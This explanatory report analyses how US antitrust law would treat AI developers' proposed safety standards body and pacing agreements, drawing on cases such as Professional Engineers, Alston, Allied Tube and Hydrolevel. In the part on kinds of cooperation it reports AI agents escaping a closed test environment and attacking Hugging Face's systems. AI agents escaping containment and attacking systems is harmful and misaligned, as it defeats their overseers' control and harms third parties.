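# Competition law and a global AI safety standards body: whether it needs explicit legal cover, and how US and EU rules differ

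## What do AI developers want to agree on, and why might it be illegal?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, forbids agreements and conduct that harm competition. Its best-known targets are rivals who agree on prices, output, or which customers each will serve. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, are also rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others compete for the same customers. In 2026 the heads of several of these companies said they wanted common safety rules, and some also wanted a common, slower pace of development. Three of the companies began planning a standards body, an organisation that writes common technical or safety rules and may certify that developers follow them. Competition law may prevent some of this, though probably not all of it, and much depends on what exactly the companies agree to do.

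### Acting alone and agreeing with rivals

In the United States, the main provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long limited the ban to unreasonable restraints, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. The EU counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Both provisions cover agreements but not decisions a company makes alone. Separate rules limit those decisions when the company has great market power.

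Suppose three developers each have a stronger model ready for the spring, and one holds its model back for six months of safety tests. Customers who want something better can buy from the other two, so the cautious developer loses sales. Courts don't need to police that decision, because competition already discourages it. But if all three agree to wait, customers have nowhere else to go and none of the three loses sales to the others, which is the outcome competition law exists to prevent.

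The same outcome also makes an agreement attractive on safety grounds. If one developer slows down alone, it loses ground to its rivals, and the technology arrives at much the same time anyway because they carry on. A Lawfare analysis of cooperation among the companies describes the worry that the incentive to ship products quickly will override investment in safety research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is why safety researchers want developers to coordinate, but competition lawyers will find the phrase uncomfortably close to a description of the offence.

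Good motives offer less legal protection than one might expect. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow capability development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The same fears could motivate both, but the firm expects a court to view them very differently.

It can also be hard to tell a company's own decision from an agreement. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company without waiting for anyone else to do so. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, then announced that his company would do the same. Each could have decided this alone, since, as Holland & Knight point out, the measure needs no coordination among competitors. But rivals can reach an agreement without signing anything, and plaintiffs will collect public promises made in response to each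 other as evidence of one.

### Exemptions, safe harbours and guidance

Companies that want to cooperate but fear a lawsuit look for legal cover, meaning any rule or official act that reduces or removes their liability.

An exemption removes specified conduct from the prohibition. In the United States it normally requires an act of Congress, and it protects companies from both private plaintiffs and the government, as long as their conduct fits the description. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for AI. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, their bill would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. It would not clearly cover anything else on the developers' list.

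A safe harbour sets conditions under which conduct counts as lawful or an enforcer will not challenge it. A statutory safe harbour gives firmer protection than one announced by an enforcement agency, because it binds the courts and not, at most, just that agency. The United States already has some statutory protection for joint research, but Holland & Knight consider it only partial cover for an agreement to slow down.

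Guidance is weaker still, because it explains how an agency intends to apply the law without changing it. This matters in the United States, where private plaintiffs can sue under antitrust law and recover treble damages, three times the loss they prove, whatever the agency thinks of the case. Agencies can also withdraw guidance. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, recounts how the federal agencies did so in December 2024 with their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which had described "safety zones" for certain joint projects. The agencies asked for public comment on a replacement in February 2026 but had issued none by July, when the newsletter appeared. A company that had planned a joint project around the safety zones would have had to redo its legal analysis.

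### Five kinds of cooperation

Most of the developers' proposals fall into five kinds of cooperation, listed here by how much freedom each company gives up, from least to most.

*Sharing information on threats and incidents* leaves every company free to act on the information as it likes. In July 2026, according to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. If OpenAI tells Anthropic and Google how the agents got out, the three are cooperating in this first sense. The legal risk is that a thorough incident report may also reveal what an unreleased model can do and when its maker hopes to sell it, which rivals are not supposed to tell each other.

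*Joint testing and research* goes further, because the companies produce something together. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, consortium members use the company's Mythos model to look for security holes in critical infrastructure, and share technical information and good practice. This work is useful, but membership also brings exclusive access to a preview version of a very capable model, which raises questions about who is left out. According to an April analysis in the journal ProMarket, cited by aicentral, the arrangement could breach Section 1.

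With *a voluntary common standard*, the companies write down how a careful developer behaves, but each remains free to ignore it. For example, the standard might include a shared procedure for checking, before release, whether a model can break into computer networks. A developer that skips the procedure can still sell its model but cannot claim to have followed the standard.

*Certification that decides who may release a model* removes that freedom. Holland & Knight describe a "capability checkpoint" under which the maker of a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate must obtain specified safety certificates before developing or deploying it further. Someone has to choose the rate and the certificates, and aicentral observes that a company that helps set a shared threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model passes it. A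 voluntary standard can also become a requirement without any written change. If the large cloud providers or the main business customers refuse uncertified models, a developer without the certificate is shut out in practice.

*A pacing agreement*, finally, is an agreement among developers to slow, cap or pause training or release. A simple version would forbid members from training a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power before a set date. Amodei's suggestions, as summarised by Holland & Knight, include limits on computing power, on the nature and structure of training runs, and on the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. He insists that pacing does not mean halting technical progress, but the law firm is still concerned that a court could regard an agreement on the pace of production as an output restriction, which American courts treat with particular severity. In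 June, before Amodei's essay, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had just raised as a possibility.

These categories can overlap. A certificate that takes a week to obtain is a safety check, but if it takes a year for every new model from every member, the requirement is hard to tell apart from a pacing agreement.

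### The events of September 2026

The plan for a standards body predates Amodei's September essay. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one led by the United States. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* describes his idea as a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation with federal oversight. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms make and enforce rules for their own trade under a federal regulator's supervision. FINRA's legal protection also depends on that supervision. Later that month the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator of this type.

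In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, which he thought could outrun anyone's ability to control them. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage if it behaved no better. His plan has three steps: the embedded evaluators, then coordination among frontier companies in democratic countries, then an attempt by governments to coordinate with authoritarian states.

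Amodei asks for legal help with the second step, in which the companies would set both common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He writes that some of the useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". A footnote, quoted by Holland & Knight, describes that support as "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". He does not claim that every conversation about safety needs permission.

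Other accounts of the request differ in scope. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says the waiver would let rival companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development, while *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) says it would let them agree on such limits. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) describes it as protection for developing safety standards together. Permission to discuss a limit is much narrower than permission to adopt one, and a voluntary standard may need no permission at all. The word "waiver" is also ambiguous. Congress could waive the law in a way that also binds private plaintiffs, whereas an agency could promise only that it would not sue.

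Amodei would rather not depend on an agreement among companies. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an attack on him in The American Conservative, quotes him calling "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies" the most effective method of pacing, because it also reaches companies that will not cooperate. Regulation would also have a legal advantage, because a company that obeys a statute has not thereby agreed anything with its rivals. His second essay on pacing, in November, offers principles for such legislation, which thezvi discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

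Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, quickly endorsed the September essay, at least in outline. According to Stan, Altman said two days after it appeared that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told reporters in Washington that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that the three needed no waiver to do so. He cited airlines as an industry whose members cooperate on safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the work concerned a standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei's essay, and an OpenAI spokesperson dated them to Hassabis's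 July proposal.

Anthropic and OpenAI may have been talking about different things when they appeared to disagree about whether a waiver is needed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, says that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow or halt development. Lehane could be right that such talks need no waiver, and Amodei could also be right that an agreement to limit the speed of development needs one. Altman's remark is harder to explain this way, since he had just endorsed pacing. Four consumers who sued the companies on 18 September treat the whole sequence of events as a single agreement to slow down.

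The Information also published the fullest account of the planned body, on 24 September, citing people familiar with the matter. Stan (2026) summarises that report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and adds that her outlet had not verified it. The three companies hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the body would turn the safety promises each company has already made into concrete standards of practice. The working group was still discussing whether the body should test models itself, which a centre in the US Commerce Department currently does. The companies had reportedly approached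 Sriram Krishnan, who was a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming the body's chief executive.

Most of these tasks fall under the milder kinds of cooperation, and none of those reported is a pacing agreement. Certifying auditors is different from certifying models, but it comes closer if members promise to release only models that a certified auditor has passed. The companies have not set out the body's enforcement powers, so it is unclear whether members would promise this. Until they do, the name "authority" is weak evidence of what those powers will be.

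Unlike FINRA, the body the companies now plan would have no government supervision. It would take the form of a self-regulatory organisation, but without the public regulator that normally oversees one. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but Stan reports that this version stalled because too few officials in the Trump administration backed a draft executive order.

The body is not yet clearly global either. Its three founders are American companies, Hassabis proposed American leadership, and Amodei confines his second step to democratic countries. But Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that frontier AI needs national and international standards, and OpenAI has asked the US government to lead a worldwide effort on standards for systems that improve themselves. A body with worldwide reach would have members and customers subject to several competition laws. For each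 of the five kinds of cooperation, the developers need to know whether existing law already permits it and, where it does not, whether Congress, the American enforcement agencies, the European Commission, or some combination of them could give them legal cover.

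## How does US antitrust law judge an agreement among rivals?

To win under Section 1, a plaintiff must prove that companies made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably. Courts have more than one test for what is unreasonable, and the choice of test often decides the case. If a court treats a pacing agreement like price fixing, it won't consider the developers' reasons for slowing down.

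### What counts as an agreement

An unwritten agreement can be illegal even if the companies never carry it out. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a Justice Department manual on criminal cases, which treats the agreement itself as the offence. Prosecutors have to show a "meeting of the minds" between at least two competitors, but not that either acted on it.

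Similar behaviour alone does not establish an agreement. When one petrol station raises its prices and the station across the road follows, drivers pay more, but courts won't find an agreement unless evidence suggests that the owners arranged it. Similarly, a developer that reads about the Hugging Face attack and delays its next model out of fear has not made an agreement, even if two rivals react the same way that week.

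When one executive says publicly "we will slow down if the others do" and a rival answers "we agree", the exchange sounds like an offer and an acceptance. The consumers who sued in September rely on such an exchange, since three rival executives publicly backed Amodei's essay on the day he published it, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). But supporting the idea of pacing falls short of promising to hold back a particular model.

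Two rulings on hotel pricing software suggest what else a court may want to see. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of a claim about Las Vegas hotels that used the same program. The program relied largely on public data and the hotels did not have to follow its recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust And AI*. The court refused to treat rivals as suspect merely because they had hired the same supplier and prices had then risen. In July 2026 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a similar case against casino hotels in Atlantic City. The plaintiffs alleged that each casino knew its competitors were supplying nonpublic data, that the casinos largely followed the recommendations, and that each casino's pricing went against its own interests, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology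 Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

That last allegation would be easy to make against AI developers, who have said publicly that slowing down alone would hurt them. If a company said this and then slowed down at the same time as its rivals, it would look as if they had agreed to do so. The company could reply that the Hugging Face attack gave each of them its own reason to slow down.

A promise that one company makes alone can also become an agreement later. OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could stop competing without the other project's consent. But the other project would presumably have to accept the assistance,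 as Felstead notes, and a court might then see two competitors agreeing to restrict output.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Courts apply the per se rule to rivals who fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or restrict output. Once a plaintiff proves an agreement of this kind, the court holds it illegal without asking how it affected the market or why the companies made it. Courts may occasionally condemn a harmless agreement this way, but they don't have to study a whole industry to reach a conclusion they would nearly always reach anyway. Lawyers call the agreements that deserve this treatment "naked" restraints, meaning they serve no purpose except to reduce competition.

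Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, in which the burden of proof shifts between the two sides. The Supreme Court used a three-step version in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) and again in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). Crowell & Moring's *NCAA v. Alston Signals Peril for the NCAA's Amateurism Defense* expected *Alston* to become the standard reference.

The *Alston* case shows how the steps work. The NCAA, which governs American college sport, limited what colleges could give their athletes. The athletes first had to prove that the limits substantially harmed competition. They did, because the trial court found that colleges would have offered more without the limits (Hovenkamp 2021). The NCAA then had to show that the limits had some benefit to competition, and it argued that fans value college sport partly because the players are amateurs. Even if a defendant shows such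 a benefit, the plaintiffs can still win by showing that substantially less restrictive rules would bring the same benefit. The athletes showed this for the limits on education-related benefits for athletes, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld their victory.

Constantine Cannon's *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling* points out that defendants do not have to choose the least restrictive rule possible. The Court also worried that condemning legitimate arrangements by mistake would discourage useful ones. Many plaintiffs fail at the first step. In *American Express*, the plaintiffs challenged a rule that stopped shops from steering customers towards cheaper cards. They lost because they had shown higher fees for shops, but not harm to the card market as a whole, which includes cardholders.

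The "quick look" is a shortened review that falls between these two tests. According to a 1999 Supreme Court decision about dentists' advertising, it suits agreements whose harm would be plain to someone with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics". The court skips most of the market analysis and asks the defendants to justify the agreement. In *Alston*, the NCAA wanted a quick look for the opposite purpose, to have its rules approved without a full inquiry, but the Court thought the dispute too complicated for that, according to Alston & Bird (2021). A judge who hesitated to apply the per se rule to an agreement as unfamiliar as an AI pause could still use the quick look to make the developers justify it first.

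### Restraints that a joint project needs

Rivals sometimes need to accept restrictions to do something useful together. Under the ancillary restraints doctrine, a court judges such a restriction by the rule of reason if it supports a legitimate joint project and is reasonably necessary to it. For example, chemical companies sometimes agree that one will sell the other's product so that customers have a reliable supply. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* argues that the doctrine should protect properly structured arrangements like this, even when their terms touch on price.

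In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. If they now wanted to test each other's unreleased models, neither would hand one over unless the other promised not to use what it learned to improve its own products. They might also agree to keep both models off the market until the tests ended, say for three weeks. A court could plausibly regard both promises as ancillary, because the testing depends on them. But it would doubt that three weeks of testing required a promise to release no new models for a year.

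### The engineers' safety defence

The best-known attempt to defend a restraint on safety grounds came from the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to quote a price before a client had hired them. Clients could therefore compare engineers' reputations but not their fees. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that the ban protected the public, because engineers who competed on price would bid too low and then skimp on the work, and people could get hurt.

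In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence. Justice John Paul Stevens did not classify the ban as price fixing, but he wrote that no elaborate study of the industry was needed to see the harm in an "absolute ban on competitive bidding", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The Court called the safety argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided, in passing the Act, that competition gives buyers better results in safety as well as price, and judges could not reopen that decision for one profession, even if low bids sometimes did lead to unsafe buildings.

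The decision stopped the society from forbidding competitive bids but left individual engineers free not to bid, as *The United States Supreme Court Decision* (Quinn, 1980) explains. The Court also upheld an order barring the society from publishing the view that competitive bidding was unethical, though Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented from that part. A trade body that lost a similar case over AI might therefore have to give up some of its public advice as well as its rules.

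On its broadest reading, the decision rules out every safety argument. The Court said that an exception for dangerous goods and services would in effect repeal the Act, since cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all kill people. Its later language gives little more support to such arguments. In *Alston*, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*, the Court noted that it had consistently rejected claims that organisations should be exempt because their restraints served "uniquely important social objectives". IPWatchdog (2021) reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch also repeated that the Act rests on "one assumption alone", that competition is the best way to allocate resources.

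However, the engineers' safety argument was specifically that competition itself was the danger. They could instead have published a method for checking whether a bridge would bear its load, and kept competing on price. They could have defended that method as a help to competition, because it would have given clients who can't judge a design a better way to compare offers. The 1978 opinion leaves room for this defense, since the Supreme Court accepted that professional rules can promote competition and can qualify for the rule of reason. A shared test of whether an AI model can break into computer networks is more like the load calculation than the ban on bidding.

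This narrower reading seems the better one, but it offers little help in defending a pacing agreement, whose supporters also treat competition itself as the danger. In Lawfare, Felstead suggests that a court might be more charitable to AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But bad engineering also endangers third parties, since most people who drive across a bridge didn't hire its engineer. The AI risks are larger, but nothing in the 1978 decision suggests that a large enough danger would change the rule.

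### The carmakers' agreement on pollution controls

The US government has also sued companies for agreeing to hold back a technology, though the case never went to trial. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in Los Angeles. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing equipment to reduce car exhaust pollution, and in buying patents on it. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the government itself had encouraged the carmakers to work together on the problem, but the Justice Department alleged that they had used their cooperation to delay a solution.

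Part of the dispute concerned a 1955 agreement in which the companies licensed their patents to one another. If every company can use every other company's inventions, none gains much by inventing something first or has to fear that a rival will. Yet such an agreement also sounds like the sharing that safety researchers want from AI developers.

The companies settled in October 1969 by accepting a consent decree, which is a court order on terms both sides accept. They admitted nothing and paid no fine. The decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The restrictions were hard to remove. In 1981 the court cancelled an order that would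 have let the decree lapse, because the companies and the Justice Department had not followed the procedure that Congress requires. The two sides agreed on a modified version the next year.

The settlement did not stop others from suing. By April 1970, private plaintiffs around the country had filed enough suits for treble damages that a judicial panel combined them in California. Fifteen states asked the Supreme Court for permission to file their own case there directly. According to the 1973 ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the private plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay in developing the devices. It is hard to prove when a technology would have arrived if companies had competed to develop it.

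No court made findings against the carmakers, so the decree is weak authority for the claim that agreeing to slow a technology is illegal. AI developers could add that the carmakers allegedly held back a safety technology, whereas pacing is meant to let safety catch up. Still, both agreements would work by removing each company's fear that a rival will get ahead. The case also shows that the government can encourage companies to cooperate and later sue them over how they did it.

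Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, warns that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could lead to charges of quality fixing, in which competitors agree not to improve their products. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his warning and compares it with a European case against carmakers. A safety standard could raise this problem if its members promised to do no more than it requires.

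### Is a pacing agreement illegal per se?

The argument for applying the per se rule is that developers who agree to pause are competitors agreeing to stop developing and releasing products, and the Supreme Court ordinarily condemns limits on output, whatever the motive. Holland & Knight cite a 1990 case in which Washington lawyers who defended poor clients at public expense agreed to take no new cases until the city paid them more. The Court held the agreement illegal per se, even though better pay might well have improved their clients' defence.

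John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the campaign group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers have weakened their position by the way they describe their agreement. Antitrust economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output, he told reporters, and these companies have announced that theirs would. They could have talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases only as a consequence. Changing the description alone wouldn't fool a court for long, but companies that actually built their agreement around joint testing would have a better case.

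How the agreement works therefore matters a great deal. The most developed proposal comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model failed would stop training and releasing it. The others would hear of the failure and stop work on similar models. Work would resume after an investigation, once the developers had met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead assesses four ways of putting this into practice:

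- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If the developers sign a contract with one another that obliges them to pause, they run a considerable risk under the per se rule.
- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells everyone when to pause, the arrangement is easier to defend but still risky.
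- If a law requires the pause, developers who obey it do not violate antitrust law.

The shared auditor is the most interesting of these schemes because the Ninth Circuit has said that rivals may hire the same supplier without being treated as having agreed with each other. But a developer would be unlikely to let a rival's failed test halt its own work unless it expected the rival to accept the same condition. According to Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, a deputy head of criminal enforcement in the Antitrust Division, says prosecutors picture the supplier as the hub of a wheel and its contracts as the spokes, then look for the "rim", an agreement among the competitors themselves. The rim would be easy to find in the auditor scheme, since each contract makes sense only if the others exist. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor using objective tests would still give the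 developers a respectable argument that the rule of reason should apply.

The main precedent for that argument is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), about limits on how many college football games could appear on television. The Supreme Court recognised that the limits restricted output but declined to apply the per se rule, because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some rules. The NCAA still lost under the rule of reason. Unlike a sports league, frontier models plainly can exist without a pacing agreement. Developers might reply that *safe* frontier models are a different product, which a race will never supply, but the Court warned in *Alston* that a defendant cannot "relabel a restraint as a product feature" to escape the law. Courts may also decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of agreement, and none of them has much experience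 with pauses in AI training.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, takes a more favourable view. He argues that agreements to prevent catastrophic risks increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. An AI disaster could shrink the industry far more than a few months' delay would. But the developers can call the pause ancillary only if it serves a broader collaboration. That condition is met if they are jointly investigating a dangerous capability and no member could safely continue until they understand it, but not if the pause is the whole agreement.

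Under the rule of reason, the developers would still have to show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiffs could then propose less restrictive ways to achieve it. The plaintiffs would probably start with Amodei's own embedded evaluators, which require no agreement. The developers would answer that evaluators can find a problem but can't make anybody stop. A court might accept that argument if the pause applied only to models that had failed a test. It would be much less likely to accept a fixed limit on everyone's computing power, which would hold back models whether or not they were dangerous. Such a limit is also the version most likely to fall under the per se rule instead of the rule of reason.

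Developers could try to reduce the risk by keeping the agreement loose, but it would then do less for safety. As Felstead points out, a pause works only if members commit to it, notify one another, verify that everyone has stopped and punish those who haven't. Each of these measures also gives a plaintiff evidence that the agreement exists.

### Who can sue, and for what

Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is higher, and an individual faces up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors reserve criminal charges for naked agreements such as price fixing, which companies usually try to hide. A prosecution over a pause that executives announce publicly and defend on safety grounds would be unusual, but Section 1 does not rule one out. The department can also file a civil suit asking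 a judge to prohibit the agreement, as it did with the engineers and the carmakers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has only civil powers, which come from a separate statute against unfair methods of competition. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

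State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' antitrust laws, whether or not the federal government does. Legal 500 reports that twelve of them recently challenged the merger of Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery after the Justice Department had declined to, and obtained a settlement with conditions. So even if developers persuaded the White House to tolerate a pacing agreement, any state could still challenge it.

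Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases. A successful plaintiff recovers treble damages and its legal costs. Liability is also joint, so each member of a conspiracy is responsible for the losses that all of them caused. Suppose that three developers agree to a pause and a court finds that it cost their customers $1 billion. The award is $3 billion, and the customers can collect all of it from any one of the three, even one with a small share of the market. If one developer settles early for $200 million, the other two still owe $2.8 billion between them, and federal antitrust law gives them no right to make the first pay more. Each developer therefore has a reason to settle before the others do.

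An investigation is expensive even if it finds nothing. Investigations into suspected collusion have no fixed timetable and can last for years. Clubic describes companies having to hand over millions of pages of documents while investigators question their executives and secure the devices of several hundred employees.

Private plaintiffs have to prove that the agreement harmed them, which is a serious obstacle. A federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Subscribers who sue over slower AI progress will have to show that they would have had better models sooner without the agreement. Developers may supply that proof by announcing that they have finished a model and are holding it back under an agreement with rivals.

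## Would a standards body be protected under US law?

Private bodies write many of the safety standards that American industry follows, and most of that work is lawful. But US law protects these bodies only in part, because the experts on their committees often work for competing companies, and a rule about what counts as safe can push a rival's product off the market. A private AI body with open procedures could benefit from a 2004 statute that limits what plaintiffs can win from it, but the statute would not give the participating companies the same benefit. Courts have found a much broader immunity in the securities industry, but it depends on a government regulator, which the developers' planned body doesn't have.

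### Three misused standards

The American Gas Association tested gas burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners, an Illinois manufacturer, submitted its ceramic burner twice and never got the seal. It sued the association and ten of its members, some of them gas suppliers and others burner makers. The company alleged that the tests had no objective standards, that its competitors influenced the results, and that the gas suppliers refused to provide gas for its burners because they lacked the seal.

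The lower courts dismissed the case, partly because the public could still buy plenty of other burners. The Supreme Court revived it in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), reasoning that the company couldn't sell its burner, however good, to people who couldn't buy gas for it. The Court decided only that the case could go ahead, and the allegations had not yet been proved. AI developers need computing power much as burners need gas, and Google, one of the planned body's founders, sells computing power to other developers. If the founders agreed that Google would refuse to run uncertified models, a small developer without its own data centres could bring a similar claim.

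A standards body can also be liable for what its volunteers do. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with over 90,000 members, published a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, since a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades, but in 1971 it lost an important customer to Hydrolevel, a newer competitor whose device included a short time delay.

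John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the requirements. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who also wrote the answer. His answer implied that such devices were unsafe, and ASME sent it on its own stationery without checking it. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets except its lawsuit for salvage value.

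In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, even if it had neither approved the scheme nor stood to gain from it. The letter harmed Hydrolevel because customers trusted ASME, and only ASME could supervise everyone who wrote in its name. The Court also held that being a non-profit organisation did not exempt ASME from treble damages.

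In the third case, a company misused the standard-setting process without breaking the standards body's rules. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 the code allowed steel tubing around the electrical wires in a building, but not plastic. A maker of plastic tubing proposed a change, and one of the association's expert panels approved it, which left the decision to a simple majority at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel tubing, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote, and the proposal lost 394 to 390.

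The association's board let the result stand because the steel group had got round the rules without breaking them, but a jury awarded the plastic maker $3.8 million, before trebling. Companies may lobby governments together without antitrust liability, and Allied argued that it had been trying to influence the governments that would adopt the code. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Allied had helped make the decision inside a private body instead of trying to persuade an independent one.

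The jury held Allied liable even though it also found that the company had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic tubing was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The association later approved plastic tubing, first for buildings of less than three storeys and by 1987 for all buildings.

### What an AI standards body would need

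In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court said it wasn't setting out the rules of liability for private standard setting, but it noted that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, sell or buy certain products. It said safety standards can still help competition if they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and if the procedures stop members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. Most lower courts therefore apply the rule of reason to such standards.

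An AI body would need technical grounds for each requirement, and its tests should give the same result whoever built the model. It would also need open participation and a balance of interests. Otherwise its three founders could exclude a competitor without packing a meeting, because they would already hold all the votes. Allied's lawyer conceded that the company's defence would have failed if the association's rules had given steel manufacturers a veto over the code.

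Companies that lose a decision need an independent body to appeal to. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME sent the complaint to the same subcommittee, which James by then chaired. After a newspaper article, ASME investigated but did not discover his part in the original letter, and it commended him for being forthright.

Suppose an AI body decided that developers must be able to shut down any model after release. Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could not comply, because anyone can download and run a copy. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in an open letter that month that restricting such models would consolidate power among a few developers. The shutdown rule might be good for safety, but if companies that mainly sell closed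 models adopted it among themselves, the excluded developers would have a case much like the plastic maker's. Hassabis's proposal for a board of independent technical experts would reduce this risk if the experts, not the founders, made the decision.

Good procedures offer less legal protection once members start to enforce a standard. In a footnote to *Allied Tube*, the Court observed that joint efforts to enforce a private standard face stricter scrutiny than an agreement on what the standard should be. So developers take a smaller risk by publishing a common test than by promising each other not to release a model that fails it.

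### The statute on joint research and standards

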